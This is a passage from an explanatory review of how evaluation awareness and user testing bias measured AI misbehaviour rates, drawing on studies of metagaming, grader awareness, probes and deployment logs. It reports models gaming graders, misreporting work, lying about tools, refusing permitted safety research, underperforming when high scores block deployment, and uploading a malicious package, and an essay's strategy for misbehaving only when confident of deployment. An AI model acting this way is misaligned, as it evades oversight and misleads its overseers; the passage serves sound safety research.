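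There is also evidence that testing matters less than other features of a user population. Zhao and colleagues ran the same moderation tool over both public collections. It flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample of 1,000 entries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. If testers were the main source of such requests, one would expect a higher rate in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where most users had come to test. WildChat's anonymity and its users' demand for erotic fiction probably explain more of the difference. However, the comparison covers only requests for forbidden content, not faults such as invented facts, which a hobbyist with a trick question is more likely to provoke.

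### WildChat against production

If the mix of users strongly affected the measured rates, a log from very different users should produce very different rates. Williams and colleagues came close to testing this by replaying 100,000 random WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and comparing the resulting misbehaviour rates with the same models' rates in ChatGPT.

The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent production traffic. The gap is clear but small, given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old and came from an anonymous website where users often asked for fiction. The WildChat estimates also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

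A separate analysis by Sheahan and Carroll covered five models and faults whose frequencies spanned four orders of magnitude. The more common a fault was in WildChat replays, the more common it generally was in production. The agreement was loose, since 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. But the replays reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the one in deployment, although none of the people who wrote the prompts had ever used that model.

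This is the best reply to the worry that testers distort the rates. WildChat and ChatGPT recruited their users in very different ways, so the samples probably contain different shares of hobbyists, jailbreakers and scripts. If a modest change in those shares could multiply most rates by ten, the average error should have been far larger than 2.44. The result makes an enormous distortion unlikely for ordinary conversational faults.

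The check doesn't rule out a moderate distortion. Suppose half of the recorded cases of some fault came from testers. The rate for everyone else would then be about half the measured rate, an error well within a factor of 2.44. The check also compares two logs that each mix testers and ordinary users in unknown proportions. If both logs contained the same share of testers, their rates could match exactly and still be wrong for people who rely on the model.

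The average error also doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, because it counts both the same way. If testers inflated WildChat's rates, the estimates should be too high in the categories that testers like to provoke, and an average over all categories can't show that.

The testers in WildChat were also testing older models, and jailbreaks depend on the weaknesses of a particular system. In WildChat, the share of toxic responses dropped sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023. A trick that worked on GPT-3.5 may have no effect on GPT-5.4, so replaying it would produce an ordinary refusal, whereas current testers use tricks that work on current models. The replays could therefore understate how much testers distort the rates in a current log, even if their share of the traffic had stayed the same.

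The agreement was much weaker for faults that involve tools or longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll single out six such categories:

- misrepresenting completed work
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

They report that the raw errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. They must have calculated that average differently from their overall figures, because the mean error across all eight misalignment categories, six of which are on this list, was only a factor of 3.6. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the errors were clearly larger in these categories.

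Testers are only one possible reason for the difference. WildChat users in 2023 seldom gave a chatbot work that might lead it to claim it had run a program or would report back later, so the collection lacks many of the situations in which these faults occur. Production traffic now contains them, some from users who are waiting for the result and some from users who want to catch the model lying about it. The comparison with WildChat cannot separate the two groups, so for these categories a developer would need to know why the users in its own log wrote.

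## The case that models suspect tests whoever is asking

On a third view, even if a developer could identify and delete every message from a tester, the remaining log would be biased, because a model's suspicion also depends on what it learned in training and what it expects the world to look like. The student with the chemistry question wasn't testing anything, but the model mistook her question for a benchmark item.

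If models suspect tests whoever is asking, they should sometimes mistake ordinary questions for tests, and training should be able to make a model more suspicious even if its users stay the same. There is evidence for both, but much less evidence that such mistakes are common in real use.

### Ordinary questions taken for tests

In the best-known case, in November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and argued with it about the date. He told it the year was 2025, but its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Karpathy showed it news articles and images, which it dismissed as fabricated. In a post quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he wrote that it "kept inventing reasons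 why I must be trying to trick it". Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that other users replied with similar stories about trying to convince models of facts such as who held political office.

Karpathy wasn't tricking Gemini, but he was trying out a new model, so Gemini would have been right to suspect a test. The questions in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February 2026 blog post by someone who uses several AI models at work, are more ordinary. One was about the vice president hosting an episode of a talk show from the White House. Gemini 3 Pro judged its own search results to be "almost certainly simulated" and reasoned that it was being tested on whether it could treat information about the future as real. It treated the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence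 of this. When the blogger asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model considered that it might be in a testing mode or that the system clock might be wrong.

The blogger typed at least one of the post's questions to see whether Gemini would get confused, so it was an informal test. But someone who wanted the news could have typed the same words, and the model would have had the same grounds for suspicion. The blogger also reports running into the problem often.

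Users can't avoid this cue, because it comes from the gap between the model's training data and the present, which widens for as long as the model stays in service. A log from late in a deployment could therefore contain more suspicion than one from the first weeks, even if the users and their habits were the same. A commenter on the post proposed training the model to expect that search results will one day surprise it.

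These anecdotes show that models sometimes mistake ordinary questions for tests, but not how often. People are more likely to share strange exchanges than normal ones, and the detailed examples all come from Gemini 3. The blogger also found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, so a grader looking for faults might have found none.

### How training makes a model readier to suspect

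The clearest evidence that suspicion can grow without any change in users is the metagaming study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, which OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research published in March 2026. It follows OpenAI's reasoning model o3 through a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This stage was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training.

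The researchers gave a set of alignment tests to versions of the model from different points in this stage and checked the written reasoning. The share of samples in which the reasoning described the situation as a test of the model's alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no alignment tests.

On capability tests, the same measure stayed at zero throughout, so the model had not started to call everything an alignment test. It also had not become significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests when the researchers asked it to. It apparently became more inclined to raise the possibility of a test without becoming better at recognising one. A model brings this inclination to conversations with every user, including those who give it no reason for suspicion.

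Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both capability and alignment tests, since a model rewarded for passing hidden checks does better if it can guess what they are. In a coding task that was impossible as specified, the model reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. In some runs it searched its environment for a grader it assumed existed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this kind of reasoning helps with so many tasks that heavy training may select for it in any sufficiently capable model.

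In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, which suggests the model wasn't just reasoning more about everything. Later training runs at OpenAI showed a similar increase in metagaming. OpenAI also saw more reasoning about rewards when it gave safety-trained models extra capabilities training, though it has not studied that result in depth.

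The situation still affects how much a model reasons about being tested. In one test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training in the first version but not in the second, so the increase depended on whether the model had a reason to underperform. This result does not fit a strong form of the third view, on which a trained model suspects tests everywhere.

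It is also hard to tell exactly what the model suspected. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and in one passage it called its situation both an evaluation and a training environment. A model that writes "the grader may check this" may have no view on whether the user is real.

Alignment training did not reliably remove metagaming. Between the end of the capabilities stage and the released o3, the rate fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples in the impossible coding task, and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the test where a high score blocks deployment. It dropped from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log-falsification test, but the model may have learned to leave such thoughts out of its reasoning.

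Newer models don't always voice more suspicion. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast.

### How much of it reaches real use

All of these percentages come from tests. To see whether metagaming also occurs in deployment, Schoen and Nitishinskaya searched samples of real traffic and counted only cases confirmed by manual review. They found it in about 0.03% of assistant turns in ChatGPT, in addition to the 0.01% of internal Codex conversations mentioned earlier. These two rates are not comparable, because one counts single turns and the other whole conversations, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn against comparing rates between models.

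In all the confirmed cases, the model reasoned about oversight or grading during a real session without showing any awareness that it was deployed. This is what the third view predicts, but it was very rare. Metagaming occurred in 30 of every 100,000 ChatGPT turns, making it hundreds of times rarer than stated suspicion in the alignment tests at the end of o3's capabilities training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, describes a similar contrast. The company's researchers looked for "grader awareness", meaning signs in the model's internal activations that it expected something to grade its work. In coding tasks, it increased over training, mainly in environments where a model could easily exploit the grader, but it was low in transcripts of real work inside Anthropic. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports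 grader awareness in about 24% of episodes in the exploitable training environments and about 3% in deployment. The training measurements come from a somewhat different version of the model, so they may not describe the released one exactly.

The contrast suggests that the model responds to features of its situation and does not expect a grader everywhere. To find out which features matter, Anthropic took prompts from the training environments, rewrote the user's message to sound more realistic and added parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. Grader awareness fell only modestly, perhaps because the task itself sustained it. The experiment used training tasks, so it doesn't show how often real users' tasks have the same effect.

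### Good behaviour that depends on oversight

Even rare suspicion could matter if a model behaved well only because it expected someone to be checking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that such a model would behave well only in the part of deployment where it believes it is monitored. In their example, a model working where storing data is sensitive might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its actions are less likely to be logged and reviewed, and so misbehave.

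The belief can also mislead a developer in the opposite case, where the model has bad tendencies. If the model wrongly assumes that someone is always watching, its behaviour in deployment will look good, and the developer will learn less about those tendencies from releasing it.

This argument is a particular problem for logs, because they contain only stored conversations. The ChatGPT sample described earlier left out Temporary Chats and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. If the context indicated that nobody would keep the conversation, a model of this kind could behave worse in exactly the conversations that the developer never samples. Deleting testers from the log would not correct this bias. There is no evidence that any released model behaves this way in ordinary chats, and a chat model may have no information about how its conversation will be stored.

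A model that expects someone to grade its answer is also sometimes right, because developers sample real conversations and grade them. OpenAI notes that training, testing and deployment are becoming less distinct in other ways. Companies monitor deployed models and build tests from real sessions, and they could use deployment transcripts to train later models. So a developer can't remove this kind of suspicion just by making tests more realistic or persuading the model that its users are genuine.

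Schoen and Nitishinskaya also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers turn the misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests, then improve the model's scores on them. Misbehaviour that occurs only when nobody is watching never becomes a test, so this process may keep selecting for models that correctly judge when they are being watched.

### Suspicion that belongs to the task

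One reply is that models do suspect tests in real use, but that this doesn't make the log wrong. An example from Anthropic's system card shows why. In a test, Claude Mythos 5 found that a machine was about to dispense the blood thinner warfarin at ten times the normal dose, with no pharmacist on duty. The model called this "a classic agentic safety test", worked out what the correct behaviour for the evaluation would be, and decided it should raise the alarm but not change the prescription itself.

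A real hospital's system could contain the same error. The model would then receive much the same text and would probably suspect a test there too. If it did, its behaviour in the test would be a good guide to its behaviour at the hospital.

Souly and colleagues make this argument about suspicion caused by the task. It is even stronger for a log than for a replay, because the tasks in a log are real by definition. A fault rate measured from the log already includes the effect of any suspicion those tasks cause, so a developer who wants to know how often users meet the fault doesn't need to correct the rate.

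Souly and colleagues also saw refusals, though not suspicion, carry over from their tests to their own work. In the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that it found concerning. It also refused in a real chat when a researcher asked only for help formatting text that described the test scenarios. In a real coding project, it refused to help another researcher until they added a file explaining why the work was important.

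The argument depends on the tasks matching, and for the most serious risks they probably don't. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that many of those risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models are probably not yet given. A model that knows roughly how companies use it could therefore reasonably suspect a test whenever it is given such a task.

Anthropic had a model rate how suspicious its test scenarios were, from one to ten, with a request for weapons-grade nuclear material near the top and a question about money and happiness at the bottom. More suspicious scenarios produced more awareness of evaluation on every measure Anthropic used. If models are just as suspicious in real situations of that kind, the tests reflect deployment and the awareness is less worrying. If some of those real situations don't arouse suspicion, the tests could be misleading. Anthropic can't yet tell which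 is true, because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparable stakes. For the same reason, searching a larger log of ordinary chats is unlikely to settle the question.

The match may not last either. If hospitals begin to use agents routinely and descriptions of that work enter the training data of later models, a dangerous prescription might look to those models like an ordinary part of the job. They might then be less careful than earlier models that were careful because they expected a grader, in which case the old log would no longer predict behaviour on the same task.

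### Whether a model can be sure it is deployed

*Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness*, a 2026 essay, offers another reply. It considers a model with harmful goals that understands that developers will test it before release. Such a model doesn't need to recognise any test, because it can behave well by default and misbehave only when it is confident that the situation is real and that it can gain something.

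Confidence of this kind requires evidence that a test could hardly produce. By Bayes' rule, after an observation *o*,

odds of deployment = prior odds × P(*o* | deployment) / P(*o* | test).

A model that starts with even odds and sees evidence 20 times as likely in deployment as in a test will be about 95% sure that it is deployed. To be 99.9% sure, it needs evidence about 1,000 times as likely. A friendly user with a plausible story is much weaker evidence, because an evaluator can write the same story. The essay's example of stronger evidence is a message that the model writes to a public blockchain and then sees recorded there, which would be very expensive to fake.

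Until it sees such evidence, the model holds back because of its doubt, so mistaking deployment for a test looks fairly harmless, or even useful. Igor Ivanov, who designs alignment tests, considers this mistake an "acceptable byproduct" of making tests and real use hard to tell apart. Commenters on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* joked that people could solve alignment by behaving so oddly that models always think they are in a simulation.

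A log from such a period would give an accurate misbehaviour rate, since the misbehaviour really would not be happening. But it would be a mistake to assume that the rate will stay low once the model is sure it isn't being tested. A model with no harmful goals may also take a real problem less seriously if it suspects the problem is an exercise.

Failures of this restraint might not show up in a log. The essay supposes that a model becomes confident in 1% of high-stakes situations. If one turn in 10,000 were high-stakes, the model would misbehave in one turn per million. A random sample of 700,000 turns would then have about a 50% chance of including no misbehaviour.

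Logs are more useful against another strategy in the essay, which requires no awareness of tests or deployment. A model could misbehave at random in one of every 10,000 interactions. It would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and would then misbehave hundreds of times a day across millions of real interactions. The same sample of 700,000 turns would contain about 70 cases, so a large log is clearly more informative here than a short series of tests, provided that the grader recognises the cases. The essay does not explain how a model could do this without visible reasoning.

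In a comment on the essay, Schoen objected to treating confidence in deployment as a separate thing to measure. A model might know that a copy of o3 runs at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, and expect that a copy of itself will run there too. If its goals were easiest to pursue from there, it could wait for signs that it was running at Los Alamos. Showing that it can't generally tell deployment from a test would then give false reassurance. The essay's lead writer mostly agreed, but defended the term as a way to get people to think about strategies that "evaluation awareness" leaves out. A model that waited for Los Alamos could show no misbehaviour in a log of consumer chats, whether or not it suspected that its users were testing it.

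## What measures of suspicion can and cannot show

Much of the disagreement between the three views comes from measuring different things. The case that logs are nearly clean relies mainly on what models write in their reasoning. The worry about testers is about what users intend, and the worry that models suspect tests no matter who is asking is about what a model believes while it answers. Nobody can observe intentions or beliefs directly, so researchers question the model afterwards, search its reasoning or examine its activations, and these methods often give different results.

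### What the 5.38% counts

GPT-5.2 classified 5.38% of ChatGPT conversations as evaluations. If "test" means a test run by the developer, all of these are false positives. If it means any message sent to learn about the model, GPT-5.2 classified the informal tests correctly and misclassified only the schoolwork. Williams and colleagues give no count for either group, so under this broader definition, most of the classifications could be correct or most could be wrong.

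The true share of tests also depends on how many the detector missed. Let *t* be the share of conversations that are tests in this broad sense. The detector's sensitivity *S* is the share of tests that it flags, and its false-alarm rate *A* is the share of real requests that it flags. The flagged share *F* is then

F = S × t + A × (1 − t),

which gives

t = (F − A) / (S − A).

The detector's lowest sensitivity on OpenAI's own evaluations was 0.989. If it did as well on users' informal tests and raised no false alarms, the true share of tests would be 0.0538 / 0.989, or 5.4%. With the same sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share would be 0.4%. If the detector caught half of the informal tests and raised no false alarms, the share would be 10.8%. The table gives the share for these and other combinations.

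| Sensitivity | No false alarms | 2.5% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 26.9% | 16.5% | 2.5% |

The top row is probably too optimistic about the detector. The detector relied largely on obvious format cues, which OpenAI's evaluations have and many users' tests lack. It would be unlikely to catch the red-teamer who poses as an impatient customer. The schoolwork also shows that the false-alarm rate is above zero. These two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, so if half of the flagged conversations were schoolwork and the detector caught half of the tests, the true share would again be 5.4%.

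A larger sample would not resolve the uncertainty in the estimate. With 299,000 conversations, chance moves the flagged share by only about 0.04 percentage points, but raising the assumed false-alarm rate from zero to 5% cuts the estimate in the top row by more than 90%.

### How wording and labels move the result

The flagged share also depends on how researchers phrase the question. Pimpale, Giles and colleagues (2025), in *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, tried 162 wordings on 198 chat and agent transcripts. How well a wording worked for one model and one set of transcripts was a poor predictor of how well it would work elsewhere. Some of this variation may be noise, because the researchers mostly asked each question once per transcript to save money. Averaging over many wordings gave better-calibrated answers than using one.

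Fabien Roger tried two similar wordings on Anthropic's internal Claude Code traffic and described the results in a comment to Pimpale and colleagues. With the first, he asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether a prompt's main purpose was to help a real user or to test the AI's performance. He asked this three times for each of 100 randomly chosen prompts, and the model judged 94 of them to be real every time. Roger thought the other six might be internal tests.

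The second wording produced many more false alarms, even on prompts that were clearly ordinary work. In the version Pimpale and colleagues published, the questioner poses as an auditor who has found possible synthetic evaluations among real conversations. This leads the model to expect tests, which probably makes it more likely to think it has found one.

The result for the first wording suggests that false alarms can be rare, but the sample is small. Even if all 94 prompts were real, a false-alarm rate of 3% could still have produced no errors, and the same rate in ChatGPT traffic would account for more than half of the 5.38%. Roger also didn't report how many tests the question would miss.

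He put each prompt in a separate request and made the model answer without reasoning first. He worried that a model questioned at the end of its own conversation might excuse bad behaviour by calling the situation fake, even though it had thought the situation was real until then. Pimpale and colleagues saw that models occasionally treated the interview itself as evidence of a test.

Scoring a detector also requires knowing the right answers. Pimpale and two co-authors each rated how realistic the transcripts appeared, and used their average rating as the correct answer. Their ratings agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.60 for chats and between 0.48 and 0.67 for agent transcripts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers was about 0.9. The two models evidently used similar criteria for what looks like a test,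 but those criteria may not be a good guide to why someone sent a message.

The project led to a larger study by Needham and colleagues, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). The study used 1,000 prompts from 61 datasets, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of the field. On the scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

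A detector that scores well on such a benchmark can still raise many false alarms in a log, where tests may be scarce. Suppose that 1% of conversations are tests, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Only about one in twelve flagged conversations would be a test.

Researchers can avoid disagreements between raters by labelling each transcript according to its source, counting everything from a benchmark as a test and everything from a log as real use. This brings back the problem with the 5.38%. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that users in a real log may be testing the model with jailbreaks.

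Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute used two kinds of question to compare real Claude Code sessions with simulated ones. In the pairwise comparison described earlier, the model had to choose between a real session and a simulated one, so the result can't show how often it would mistake a real session for a test if it saw that session alone.

The other method does measure this, by loading a single session into the model's context and asking whether the session came from an evaluation. For ordinary tasks, models answered yes about equally often for real and simulated sessions. This is good evidence that the simulation was realistic, but weaker evidence about suspicion in real use, because the two rates could match whether both were low or both high.

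### Suspicion that models do not state

Verbalised awareness is closer to what happens in a log than answers to these questions are, because the model raises the possibility of a test unprompted. But it misses suspicion that the model never states.

The Institute's tests of two Anthropic models, which Donnelly and colleagues cite from a system card, show how much the choice of measure can matter. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the test situations as evaluations, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who tracked only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness had dropped by about four-fifths.

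Neither pair of figures gives the true rate of suspicion. Some of the 45.5% may reflect suspicion that arose only when the researchers asked. But the increase shows that fewer mentions of suspicion do not necessarily mean a model is worse at recognising tests.

The measured rate also depends on which text researchers can see. In the Institute's sabotage tests, GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but Souly and colleagues had no access to its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose reasoning they could read, mentioned the possibility in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting.

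Training can widen the gap between what a model suspects and what it writes. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained two models against their written reasoning in about 7.8% of episodes. This may have taught the models to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the content of its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

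Anthropic has treated unspoken suspicion as a problem for its tests since at least 2025. It said it withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from some extreme scenarios, such as blackmail, because the model had often said it was being tested and the company expected that it was also aware of this when it did not say so (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe and that its measures are imperfect.

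This warning is about recognising real tests, so it gives only limited support to the view that models often suspect tests in ordinary use. A model that became better at telling tests from ordinary use would recognise more tests but mistake real users for tests less often.

Verbalised awareness can also overstate suspicion. The Institute counted any mention of a possible test, including hypothetical ones, but models often went on to reason as if the situation were real.

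A model's statements may also not reflect what it believes. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the internet was real, and judged that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. Verbalised awareness is therefore a lower bound on suspicion only if the grader is accurate and the model's statements reflect what it believes.

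Rates of stated suspicion also vary widely between models and logs. Donnelly and colleagues gave WildChat prompts to Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model. In 9.5% of cases, the model reasoned that someone intended to evaluate it, and in 7.5% it reasoned that the prompt looked like a test question. The rate in ChatGPT production traffic was 0.018%, but the monitor used there checked only for talk of alignment evaluations.

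This is some of the best evidence that a model can state suspicion often when it answers real users' messages. But the sample was apparently only about 200 prompts. WildChat also contains many jailbreaks, so some of the suspicion may have been justified. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the model, the users or the grader's instructions.

### What activations add

Researchers can also look for unspoken suspicion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A common tool is the linear probe. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or to an evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs, which gives a direction **v**. The score of a new prompt with activations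 **a** is

score = **a** · **v** / |**v**|,

so a higher score means that the activations look more like those for real use.

Early work with probes was encouraging. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that probes correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the models' internal recognition of tests increased predictably with size.

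Heidari and colleagues then compared probe scores with what six openly available models wrote. In every model, the probe's best layer separated WildChat prompts from honesty benchmark prompts with a score above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark prompts showed no sign of test awareness. The probe also barely predicted which answers would show it, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. For four of the six models, a random direction in the activations did at least as well.

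One explanation is that the models often suspected a test without saying so. Another is that the probe detected what benchmark prompts look like, which a model can represent without concluding that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues consider a purely superficial explanation unlikely because they matched the pairs in style and topic. But the WildChat and benchmark prompts they used to evaluate the probe differed in both style and topic.

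To choose between such explanations, researchers need to know when a model really suspects a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create cases where this is known by training Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, while keeping its suspicion out of its reasoning. The trained model printed the symbol for 14.8% of WildChat prompts. The figure fell to 0.2% when the researchers told the model that it was not being evaluated, so what it was told about its situation affected how often it printed the symbol.

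They then tested whether three kinds of tool could predict the symbol from activations before it appeared. Across four sets of prompts, the best of ten probes had a median score of 0.66. A method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.72, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.63. On WildChat alone, the best probe scored 0.79 and the word-based method 0.82. But the kind of probe that Heidari and colleagues used scored 0.48 there, no better than guessing.

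These are poor results for what should have been an easy case, since the trained model relied on obvious cues such as exam formats. But the tools may have failed partly because the symbol did not always match the model's suspicion. On two sets of agent tasks, the model printed the symbol in at most 6.3% of cases, even when told outright that it was being evaluated.

Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview is more directly relevant to deployment. Anthropic turned the model's activations just before each response into short explanations, then checked those explanations for signs of suspicion. In one simulated conversation, a credit union customer hinted at suicidal thoughts. In its written reasoning, the model treated the customer as a person in distress, but the explanations of its activations described an AI safety test.

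Across the company's automated behavioural tests, 7.6% of turns showed awareness in the text, the activations or both, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on the system card, reports that 6.5% of turns showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both.

The text alone would have revealed awareness in just 1.1% of turns. The explanations of the model's activations also missed many cases. They clearly showed suspicion in only about a quarter of the turns in which the model stated it (0.3% of all turns, out of 1.1%). If they missed unstated suspicion equally often, the true rate would be about 25% of turns instead of 7.6%. That estimate assumes that the two methods miss cases independently and that every detection is correct. Neither is certain, and some detections may be wrong because the explanations come from another language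 model, which can invent details.

As a control, Anthropic applied the same methods to 465 transcripts of real Claude Code use inside the company. Only seven of about 2,700 turns showed suspicion in the activations, and none showed it in the text. This suggests that suspicion is rare in ordinary work. If the activations again revealed only a quarter of the cases, the true rate would still be only about 1%, or 1,000 of every 100,000 turns. Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in real situations with higher stakes.

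The probe that Anthropic built for the same model was noisy and agreed only weakly with the explanations. A low reading from either method is therefore weak evidence that a particular conversation was free of suspicion. When both methods flag the same turn, the suspicion is more likely to be real.

### Matching the measure to the question

To estimate how many users are testing the model, a developer could start with prompted detection and then read random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. Unflagged conversations make up almost 95% of the log, so if one in 20 of them were a test, the detector would have missed tests equal to 4.7% of all conversations. Transcripts don't always show why someone wrote, as with the lone greetings in WildChat, so the developer would also need to ask some of the users, preferably soon after the conversation.

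Prompted detection works better for comparing a simulation with real use than for counting tests, because a detector's habitual errors affect both sides of the comparison. The similar rates for replayed and production conversations are therefore useful evidence of how closely OpenAI's replays resemble real use, even though neither rate is reliable as a count.

To find out whether a model suspected a test while answering, researchers need its reasoning and, where possible, its activations from that moment. Outside researchers often have neither for commercial models, but the developer has them and could check for suspicion in the same turns that its graders label for misbehaviour.

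## Whether suspecting a test changes what the model does

Suspicion biases a misbehaviour rate only if the model acts on it. A model that thinks "this may be a test" and then does exactly what it would have done for a real user leaves the rate unchanged, however often the thought occurs. The earlier calculation for ChatGPT assumed that a suspicious model never misbehaves, which is an extreme case. More generally, a developer needs to know

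effect of suspicion = P(fault | the model suspects a test) − P(fault | it does not, in the same situation).

If suspecting a test makes the model behave better, the log will look better than the model's behaviour towards users it takes to be genuine, and if suspicion makes it behave worse, the log will look worse. It is hard to compare behaviour with and without suspicion in the same situation, because situations that arouse suspicion differ from others in many ways. Researchers have looked for real situations that resemble a test, and have also changed what the model believes while keeping everything else fixed. The results are mixed.

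### Six agents that did worse in the test

The study by Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI is the most relevant here because half of its comparison comes from a log. It covers long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might find a note in a folder saying that another team still needs the files.

A safety test called "Respecting Warnings" constructs such situations. For comparison, Hsu and Arnesen gathered production decisions that depended on a similar distinction, using anonymised Codex sessions. The gap is the difference between a model's success in the test and its success in the real cases.

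All six models did worse in tests, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. If they were on their best behaviour in tests, they should have done better. With the largest gap, a model that heeded 80% of real warnings would heed only 42.6% in the test, so it would appear to fail almost three times as often as it really does.

The models also talked about being tested far more often in the test, doing so in 57.0% to 83.7% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. This does not show that awareness caused the worse performance, because the test and the real cases may have differed in other ways. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that the matching is approximate. A constructed scenario has to give the model a reason to ignore the warning, so the agent may have to give up more to obey it there than in an ordinary coding session.

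The agreement between the six models doesn't remove this worry. If the constructed warnings were harder to obey, every model's test score would fall, so the six results are not independent evidence. All six also ran in one company's coding agent, which is a narrow basis for a claim about AI models in general.

The test scores gave a poor estimate of how often each model would ignore a real warning, but they were still useful for comparing how careful the models were. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in production.

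### What the model thinks the test is for

Hsu and Arnesen also examined what the models thought the test was measuring. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page or a file, hoping the agent will obey them. A well-trained agent ignores these instructions. But a genuine warning can look very similar, since it also tells the agent to change course and doesn't come from the user. An agent that thinks it is being tested with a planted attack will probably ignore the warning, and so fail a test that actually required it to heed the warning.

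Models have some reason to think of prompt injection, because it is a common subject of safety tests. *WARP*, by Li, Chew and colleagues, examined 4,608 runs by browser agents on four published benchmarks of this kind. When asked what the runs were for, the six models classified more than half of the runs on each benchmark as evaluations.

In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models with the largest gaps were also the ones that most often stated a wrong objective. By a rough calculation, if every attempt had succeeded as often as those in which the model guessed the objective correctly, the overall rate would have risen by 15.2 points, from 46.1% to 61.3%. That is more than the smallest gap but less than half of the largest. The rate would have risen more for a model that guessed wrong more often than average, by up to 38.5 points if it had always suspected prompt injection. Misunderstanding the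 test could therefore account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it in every model.

This calculation assumes that the guess caused the result. The scenario's wording could instead have affected both, since a clear warning makes it easier to guess the test's purpose and to comply.

Hsu and Arnesen tested this by changing what they told the models. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Naming the correct objective raised the rate substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it substantially. Differences between scenarios can't explain these changes, because the researchers varied only the information about the test.

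The first of these results does not mean that suspicion has no effect on individual decisions. The models already mentioned a test in most runs, so telling them about it often gave them no new information. Telling them could also have made some attempts better and others worse, depending on what the model then took the objective to be, and these changes would cancel out in the average.

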